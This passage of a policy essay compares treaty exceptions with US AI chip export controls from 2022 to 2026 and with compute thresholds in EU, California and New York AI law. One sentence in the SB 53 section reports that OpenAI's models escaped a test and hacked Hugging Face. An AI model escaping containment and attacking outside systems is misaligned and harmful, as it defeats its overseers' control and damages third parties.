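Annual use under this exemption has stayed near 10,000 tonnes for more than twenty years, the Ozone Secretariat (2023) reported from a 2022 assessment by the treaty's methyl bromide committee. Seventeen countries account for about 94% of it. Use did not grow enough to undo the phase-out, which a critic of open-ended exemptions might have predicted, but it didn't shrink either, even as the same chemical disappeared from many farms. The critical-use exemptions were about one and a half times as large as this use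 in 2005, but the US nomination for 2009 was only half as large as this use.

The quarantine exemption also serves a legitimate purpose. An invasive insect can destroy crops or forests, and an importing country may require exporters to fumigate. By 2023 the parties had turned their attention to these uses and possible alternatives, working with the secretariat of the international plant protection treaty.

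### What the comparison can separate

| | Whaling under objection | Scientific whaling permits | Critical uses of methyl bromide | Quarantine and pre-shipment use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The state | The state, after outsiders comment | All parties, after a technical review | The state, within an exempt category |
| Does permission expire? | No | Yes, but the state renews it | Yes, it covers a named year | No |
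| Do totals become public? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do substitutes exist? | Other foods | Non-lethal methods for some data | For most uses | The parties are still examining them |
| What happened | None in 1988–1992, then 157 whales in 1993 and 581 in 2022 | 373 whales in 1987, 1,282 in 2005, none from 2020 | 16,050 tonnes in 2005, then a decline | Steady at about 10,000 tonnes a year |

All four exceptions had public totals, but only critical uses declined steadily, so publishing the totals was not enough to make an exception shrink. Publication may still have helped. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/9*, the panel reports each year how much a country nominated for each use, how much the parties agreed, and how much the country then licensed or used. Japan's published catches also gave the court its evidence that the research targets were inflated.

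An expiry date alone was not enough to make an exception shrink. Japan issued its whaling permits every year, but under the same open-ended plan and without needing anyone else's consent. Critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide also lasted a single year, but a government that wanted another had to persuade the other parties again. The comparison cannot show how much of the decline in critical uses came from expiry and how much from outside approval, because no exception had outside approval without expiry.

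The effect of outside approval is even harder to separate from the effect of available substitutes. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/4* records that by 2004 the parties recognised feasible alternatives for most uses of methyl bromide, so the exemptions might have shrunk even if each government had granted its own. The closest comparison is the quarantine exemption, which covers the same chemical under the same treaty, but it differs from the critical-use exemption both in who decides and in how easily users can switch.

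The approval procedure can itself affect whether people look for substitutes. A developed country that nominated a critical use for methyl bromide had to show that it had research programmes to develop alternatives. Japan faced no such condition for a whaling permit, and the court found no sign that Japan had studied how far non-lethal methods could replace killing. This is the best evidence that outside approval itself had an effect, though it doesn't show whether the search for substitutes succeeded.

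Self-granted exceptions can keep reluctant states inside a treaty, a benefit that catch figures do not capture. Iceland rejoined the whaling convention only with a reservation, and Japan might have left in the 1980s if it had needed other countries' consent for its permits. The parties to the Montreal Protocol kept the United States in by collectively granting it large exemptions. But they had also agreed in 1997 to ban trade in methyl bromide with countries outside the agreement, as vLex reports, which made staying out less attractive. Anyone deciding who should grant waivers from an AI training pause would also have to consider what a state would lose by leaving, since a strict approval process does little if a dissatisfied state can leave without penalty.

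## Thresholds, licences and thin enforcement: US controls on AI chip exports, 2022 to 2026

Whaling permits let a government exempt its own nationals from a rule it had agreed with other states, whereas the US government alone writes its export controls, grants the licences and can change either. In October 2022 it began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China and announced that it would refuse most applications. The requirement is still in force, but from December 2025 to May 2026 the government approved the export of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies.

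### Chips built to fit under the line

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives their purpose as limiting China's access to advanced computing for surveillance and military modernisation, including nuclear weapons design.

The rule defined the restricted chips by two measures. The first was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) gives the limit as 600 gigabytes a second. The second was processing power, with a limit of 4,800, calculated as the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second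 on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. It also exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

A chip that reached both limits needed a licence, and BIS reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refused them unless the applicant gave a strong reason not to.

Because a chip had to reach both limits, a designer could escape the rule by lowering either number. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, a version of its much faster H100 with similarly slowed links. Slower links can slow training, because thousands of chips must keep sharing results and each sits idle while it waits for data. But engineers can reorganise the work so that the chips exchange less. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis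 of DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange limit and relied on processing power, now called total processing performance (TPP). It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have split a powerful chip into several small ones that each fell under the TPP limit. Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS's explanation that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

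The new rule had two tiers. The upper tier covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and very dense chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The lower tier covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 if their density was at least 1.6, and from 1,600 if their density was at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. Its TPP was little more than 1% below the 2,400 limit, and it was not dense enough for the 1,600 limit to apply.

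| Nvidia chip | TPP | Data exchange with other chips (GB per second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free | Restricted |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free | Restricted |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Free | Free |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |

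Nvidia broke no rule by designing these chips, since designers can see from a published limit what they may sell. The 2023 limit was also stricter than the first. The H800, designed to meet the first limit, had all of the H100's processing power, while the H20, designed to meet the 2023 limit, had only about 15% of it, which made it a poor chip for training.

However, the H20 had more memory than the H100 and could read it faster, and neither version of the rule covered memory. Memory speed matters most when people use a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly to produce an answer. Developers were then starting to get better results by letting models compute for longer on each question, so memory speed became more valuable after BIS wrote the rule. This was drift, although it took about two years instead of decades.

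### From refusal to case-by-case permission

In April 2025 the US government, without changing its published limits, told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory or data-exchange speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD, a smaller American rival, accepted the same terms for a similar chip.

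The April letter made the control stricter through layering, and the July promise was conversion. The payment was new, and critics questioned whether the arrangement was lawful, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The payment also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales it had restricted for security reasons.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this followed intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and that Nvidia agreed to give the government 25% of the sales. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) describes the payment as a tariff.

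The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into the regulations on 15 January. BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory that transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. It did not change the limits that determine which chips need a licence. The new TPP cutoff is more than four times the 4,800 at which BIS had once presumed denial. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the new cutoff just above an existing product.

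Applicants had to meet several conditions:

- American customers must not wait longer for chips because of the exports, and the exports must not divert factory capacity from them.
- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users based in China and seven other places.
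- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment.

BIS had also learned from the A800 and the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under earlier limits. The new policy applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so Nvidia cannot design another to fit just under 21,000. The cap on shipments is less firm because it rises with US sales. A company that has sold a million units of a chip to American customers may send 500,000 to China.

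### Licences for 879,868 chips

US law normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact figure as 879,868. That is about 26% of the chips requested, although some of the other requests may still have been waiting for a decision.

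EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers:

| Buyer, with its subsidiaries | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| DiDi | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

ByteDance and Tencent each received one approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips and another, through a subsidiary, for 75,000 AMD chips. In all, seven approvals were for exactly 75,000 chips, which looks more like a standard ceiling than an estimate of what each buyer needed.

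An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a buyer used 75,000 of them for a single training run and kept them 40% busy, a realistic rate, they would perform 3 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). The list does not itself forbid exports, and according to Inquisitr some of the buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licences. Even so, the approvals fit poorly with the export controls' stated aim of slowing China's military modernisation.

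The tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". According to Legis1, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that very few H200s had shipped, although licences worth roughly $10 billion had been approved. In November, Stanciuc reported that H200s were piling up in Hong Kong because the Chinese government was withholding import approval, and that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed chips in the H200's family to China.

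For most of 2026, China's own government did more than the American licence requirement to keep H200s out of China. Shipments alone would make the control look almost as strict as before, because they don't reflect how much the United States was now willing to permit. Approvals show that change but exaggerate how much computing power China had gained. Approvals are still the better measure of the rule, because the licences would have allowed the chips to be shipped if the Chinese government had let them in.

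Also on 19 November, Stanciuc summarised *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, a report by the technology news site The Information. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said that in some cases he told staff to approve exports over the objections of other departments. *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) likewise describes scrutiny of the department for clearing Chinese companies despite security concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. The claim about Kessler rests on anonymous sources, and "recent months" may not include the period covered by the committee's tables. If the claim is accurate, case-by-case review was less independent than the January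 rule implied.

Generous licensing began before the current administration. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023) covers the first three months of 2022, when Joe Biden was president. The companies were Chinese firms on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List.

### A small agency with a large job

The January conditions are difficult to check. BIS has to judge whether American customers will wait longer for chips, whether a factory would have made something else instead, and who will rent the chips once they are in China. The laboratory test confirms what a chip can do before it leaves the United States, but not where it ends up. BIS promised to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of what applicants certify, and expected about 100 more applications a year under the new policy.

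Uncertainty about the rules adds to BIS's work. BIS held a public briefing on the first chip rule less than a week after releasing it. By then Kendler, the official in charge of export administration at the time, had already received more than 100 questions (Kendler 2022).

Legis1 reports that in 2026 the administration asked Congress to raise BIS's budget by $215 million to $450 million, which implies an existing budget of about $235 million. Kessler called the enforcement unit "overburdened" and said the increase would pay for more than 300 new enforcement officers. The existing budget has to cover every product BIS controls, from machine tools to software, and only about a dozen of its officers work abroad, checking that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. The H200 licences alone were worth more than forty times the agency's yearly budget. A 25% share of those sales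 would be $2.5 billion, about ten times the budget, though none of it would automatically go to enforcement.

*Structural Deregulation* (2021), by the law professors Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs, describes how a president can weaken an agency by leaving posts empty, moving resources elsewhere, ignoring its experts, overloading it with busywork or damaging its reputation. It contrasts this structural deregulation with substantive deregulation, the repeal or loosening of particular rules. Repealing a rule usually requires a public procedure, and opponents can sue. Weakening an agency affects every rule it enforces, but it seldom produces a single decision that anyone can challenge in court. The damage can also last longer, because a new president can restore a rule more quickly than a skilled workforce.

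BIS fits this description only in part. The administration asked Congress to nearly double the agency's budget, so it is not starving BIS of money. The staff shortage seems to come from work growing faster than funding, which is drift. The reported pressure on licensing staff is closer to what Freeman and Jacobs mean, since officials who overrule security experts are setting aside expertise that the agency is supposed to use. The two problems need different remedies, because more officers could catch more smuggling but would not change the outcome of an application that the head of the agency wanted approved.

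Courts offer little protection against looser chip controls. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual public comment requirements and from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge agencies in court. The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright*, which made loose readings of old statutes harder to defend, therefore matters much less for chip licences than it would have for the Federal Reserve's limit on securities business. The remaining check is Congress, where Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 for a bill that would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Another bill would give BIS more staff, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

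### The case for selling and the case against

According to Caputo and Curi, Huang persuaded Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that selling China less powerful chips is good for American security. On this view, Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia's chips have less reason to develop their own and will remain dependent on American technology. The administration also says that the chips it allows are generations behind the latest ones. The H200 came out in 2023 and was one generation behind Nvidia's main chips in 2026, according to Stanciuc. Kessler defended the January rule by saying that export controls should evolve with technology.

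Critics reply that China will use the chips to strengthen its AI industry and armed forces. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) describes a January House hearing at which lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all warned that American chips could help it do so. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Mast objects more to the lack of assurance that chips will not reach the Chinese military than to the exports themselves.

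The argument about dependence has barely been tested, because few H200s arrived. China's reluctance to import them counts against the argument, since it suggests that the Chinese government also sees dependence as a danger and wants to avoid it. If so, allowing the sales also did less harm than critics feared, at least at first. The critics have a stronger point about the conditions on buyers. The policy relies on Chinese companies to screen their own customers, which assumes that they can tell which items are meant for forbidden uses. BIS argued in 2022 that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made this harder.

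Whether the control eroded depends again on its purpose. If it was meant to keep the United States ahead, the limit can reasonably rise as American chips improve, and a licence for an older chip may be harmless. The January rule's reference to maintaining "technological superiority" suggests this purpose. But if the purpose was to deny China the computing power to design weapons, the chip's age does not matter, because an H200 performs the same calculations whether or not a faster chip exists. The 2022 rule gives more support to this second reading, and by that standard the approvals seriously loosened the control. A pause on AI training would also aim to limit absolute capability, since a model two generations behind the best could still be dangerous.

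### How suspending one rule weakened another

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send restricted chips to any company whose ultimate parent is based in China, even if the buyer itself is in Singapore or Malaysia. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. That rule moved the requirement on Chinese-owned companies to a different section of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it left the text in place. Exporters then had reason to ask whether the older requirement, now part of the new rule's text, was also suspended.

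Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo began to circulate in Washington on 29 May 2026, claiming that Chinese companies could now get the most advanced chips without restriction. Two days later, BIS published guidance that the licence requirement had never lapsed. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it. According to Tech Times, some officials privately disagreed and believed that the administration had opened the gap by accident. The article says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but only a little over a year passed between the non-enforcement announcement and the guidance.

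BIS's reading is reasonable, but an exporter could have reached the opposite conclusion in good faith. The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators go on using the chips they already had until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). At the hearing that Legis1 describes, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga pressed Kessler about this allowance because it appeared to let Chinese companies keep chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes.

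In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they own. After a trade truce between the US and China, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) stayed those changes from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. A stay lets the government make a concession by suspending a rule without repealing it. This one has a published end date, unlike the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule.

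### Closing the remote-access gap

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it does not own by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. A client alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which held that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014. Nobody was then renting out clusters able to train powerful AI models, so the exclusion had little effect. It became a serious weakness as the industry changed, and BIS left it in place for four years after the first chip rule.

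The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the gap. BIS filed this interim rule on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later. Exporters now need a licence if they know that restricted chips will go to a data centre anywhere, including in China, that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. Data centres already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on, though it exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. It also repealed the Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the government stopped enforcing it.

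According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), "significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10^17) operations a second. At 40% use, a cluster of that size would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. A Chinese company that could rent the chips for six weeks could therefore stay under the limit and still carry out a training run of the size that Scher and colleagues want to forbid. The limit applies to computing power at a given time, so it does not cap the total a developer can use over a longer period.

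BIS tried to prevent a simpler form of evasion by adding together linked data centres that work as one. But it exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat. Like the exemption for vaccine work in the rules on risky viruses, this one depends on purpose. The same chips can also train a language model, so someone will have to check what the customer is using them for.

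The government tightened the controls twice in 2026, both times soon after an embarrassing disclosure. The May guidance came two days after the memo. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to a scandal over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, since Wiley's lawyers describe the rule as long awaited. The licensing records cannot have prompted the rule, because Mast published them on the day it took effect.

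Caputo and Curi, citing six unnamed sources, report that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick's department delayed it each time. Lutnick warned that acting would start a trade war with China. A department spokesperson denied that the treasury secretary had confronted Lutnick over the delay. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually acknowledges that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The agency responsible for the control had become an obstacle to updating it, and other parts of the government had to bypass it.

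Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a long-term trend towards stricter controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". That is a fair description of the regulations, which now cover more chips, more countries and more ways of using them. It is less accurate for permission to buy chips directly, which became much easier to get in 2026. Permission could also become easier to get under the November rule, because BIS will decide case by case which overseas data centres may keep serving Chinese customers.

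## Compute thresholds in European and American AI law

US export controls restrict the chips a developer can obtain, while the European Union, California and New York have laws based on how much computation goes into training a model. These laws allow developers to train above their thresholds, but require those that do to take precautions, publish their safety plans or report accidents. When such a threshold weakens, the public loses information and safeguards, whereas a weakened pause would allow the models it was meant to stop. Even so, these laws are the closest existing evidence of how a compute limit holds up over time.

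### Where the numbers came from

The American figure goes back to an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It made companies report to the government on any training run above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Both numbers were stopgaps, because the order told the commerce secretary to work out better technical conditions and update them regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the secretary had done this, but the 10^26 figure is now in two state statutes, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53, which passed in September 2025, also uses the same phrase as the order, "integer or floating-point operations".

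The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. According to the Act's preamble, this total includes all the compute used to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is equally capable or has a similar impact.

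California's definition has no such flexibility. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute to train a model. Someone who downloads a large model and fine-tunes it with little compute is therefore not a frontier developer, even if the model's total compute exceeds the threshold.

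SB 53 places its heaviest requirements on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) and a transparency report for each model they release. A company that reaches the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold publishes a simpler report. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

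New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model (trained on its outputs) if the compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The two laws still differ. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that RAISE requires incident reports within 72 hours, whereas California's deadline depends on the incident's severity, and that RAISE gives whistleblowers no protection.

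| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Main duties above it | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | The legislature |

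### The power to change the threshold

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission does this by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within a few months. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and "the state of the art" gives it little guidance on which to do, because better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while growth in the largest training runs could be a reason to raise it. The Federal Reserve found similar latitude in the phrase "engaged principally" in the Glass-Steagall Act.

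An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. To address opponents' concerns, legislators replaced this power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, according to the California Assembly (2025). They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold.

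The change made the rule harder to reinterpret, but it also made it more likely to go out of date. An attorney general could have lowered the number, but could also have raised it, as the Fed did with its percentage. Now only a new law can change the number, so anyone content with the old threshold can keep it by blocking legislation. Galvin and Hacker expect drift under those conditions, although they would count the yearly report as some protection because it regularly puts the question before legislators.

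The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that serves the purposes of SB 53, so a looser federal threshold could lead California to loosen its own. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic published the most important evidence on the threshold.

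Politics in California currently favours strengthening AI law over neglecting it. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November the governor's office published proposals for mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, so it would matter less whether a model crosses 10^26. These are still proposals, and it took a series of alarming incidents to produce them.

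### How quickly 10^26 goes out of date

How fast a fixed threshold loosens depends on *g*, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. After *t* years, a training run at threshold *T* can achieve what would have taken *T* × *g*^*t* of compute at the start. The table gives this figure for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP at three rates that researchers and commentators have proposed.

| Years since the threshold was set | Efficiency doubles every 16 months (*g* ≈ 1.68) | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 |
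|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^28 | 7.8 × 10^29 |
| Time until 10^25 FLOP does what 10^26 did at the start | 4.4 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |

The 10^26 threshold was set in October 2023, so the third row shows how much it had weakened by October 2026. If *g* is 3, a developer can now stay just under the threshold and train a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute when Biden signed the order. If *g* is 6, the model would have needed 216 times as much.

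The slowest of these rates comes from Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which praises SB 53 but warns that a static threshold will miss equally powerful models trained with less compute. Researchers at OpenAI found the same rate in 2020 for image recognition between 2012 and 2019, but language models have improved faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months since 2012. That makes *g* about 2.8, though their range of five to fourteen months gives values between 1.8 and 5.3. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain at about sixfold.

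The two estimates for language models differ partly because the earlier one measures how well a model predicts text, while the later one combines scores from many tests of ability. Those scores also reflect what models learn after the initial stage of training. The later measure is more relevant to a law concerned with what models can do, but it depends on which tests researchers include.

A single value of *g* may also be misleading. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations on small models and could account for only a small part of the gains. They concluded that most of the rest came from improvements that help more as models get larger, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, a threshold near the largest training runs goes out of date faster than a low one, and a rate measured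 at the frontier overstates how much small developers have gained.

Outsiders also have to guess how much compute companies used. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. If the errors were larger for recent models than for older ones, efficiency has grown faster than estimated in studies that rely on such figures. Companies could settle much of this dispute by publishing their actual compute use.

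### Frontier models below the frontier threshold

According to a note published by Willison (2025), Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, even some at the frontier, still stayed below the American threshold, although the 2025 statement had suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successors would soon cross it. Kaplan added that many had used "considerably less" compute.

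backslashN reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic then clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards the total, so if Kaplan's figure had covered only the first stage of training, some of these models might still have been over the threshold.

In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, are probably exceptions that used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that matching the first Fable 5 would take about 10^26 even with the newest methods. If he is right, the threshold still covers the most capable systems, but after one more round of improvement in training methods, a model of that level could be trained below the threshold.

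Anthropic almost certainly remains a large frontier developer, since it needs only one model above the line and revenue above $500 million. What changes is which of its models the law covers. SB 53 attaches some duties to the company and others to each frontier model:

| Duty under SB 53 | What happens if a large frontier developer's new model is below 10^26 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The company must still have one, but it has to cover only its frontier models |
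| Publish a transparency report on release | The company need not publish one for this model |
| Report critical safety incidents | The duty covers frontier models; the law only encourages reports about others |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The duty covers frontier models only |
| Protect whistleblowers | The company must still do so, though the law defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models |

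The most valuable duties therefore apply model by model, and do not cover models trained below the 10^26 threshold. The practical loss may be smaller, because Anthropic and its main rivals voluntarily publish safety reports on their models and can apply one framework to all of them. But California cannot fine a company for leaving out a report that the law does not require. A company that never trains a model above the threshold has none of these duties, however capable its models are. Only firms well behind the frontier used to benefit from that exemption, but Kaplan's disclosure suggests that a very efficient developer now could too.

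The same disclosure has less effect in Europe, because a model can be well under 10^26 FLOP and still exceed 10^25. If efficient models begin to fall below the EU's threshold, the Commission can still designate them. That is an advantage over California's definition, but it replaces an automatic rule with a decision that officials must find time to make and defend.

Whether SB 53 has eroded depends on what legislators wanted from it. The statute calls for a definition that "applies to foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A threshold does not meet that standard if it misses models that their own developer describes as advancing the frontier. Legislators foresaw part of this problem. In their findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier,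 may one day pose catastrophic risk and require another law. They did not foresee that leading companies would advance the frontier with models below the threshold.

Another purpose of SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), was to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, since acting too early may entrench bad rules and acting too late may leave society exposed. The loss is serious for this purpose too, because if the state receives reports only on the models that used the most compute, it will learn least about the efficient ones, which other developers can copy most cheaply.

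### Capability that training compute does not measure well

Some of the gain per FLOP comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly rather than for predicting text. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan's post that show how much this can add. The table lists each model's pretraining loss, where lower is better, and its score on an index of overall capability.

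| Model | Loss after the first stage of training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores far higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, yet it scores below o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same prediction loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan used these figures to argue against limits based on prediction loss, but they also bear on compute thresholds. The EU and California both count reinforcement learning, so developers cannot leave it out of the total. But the law counts every operation equally, so developers can use their next 10^25 FLOP on whichever stage of training adds the most ability.

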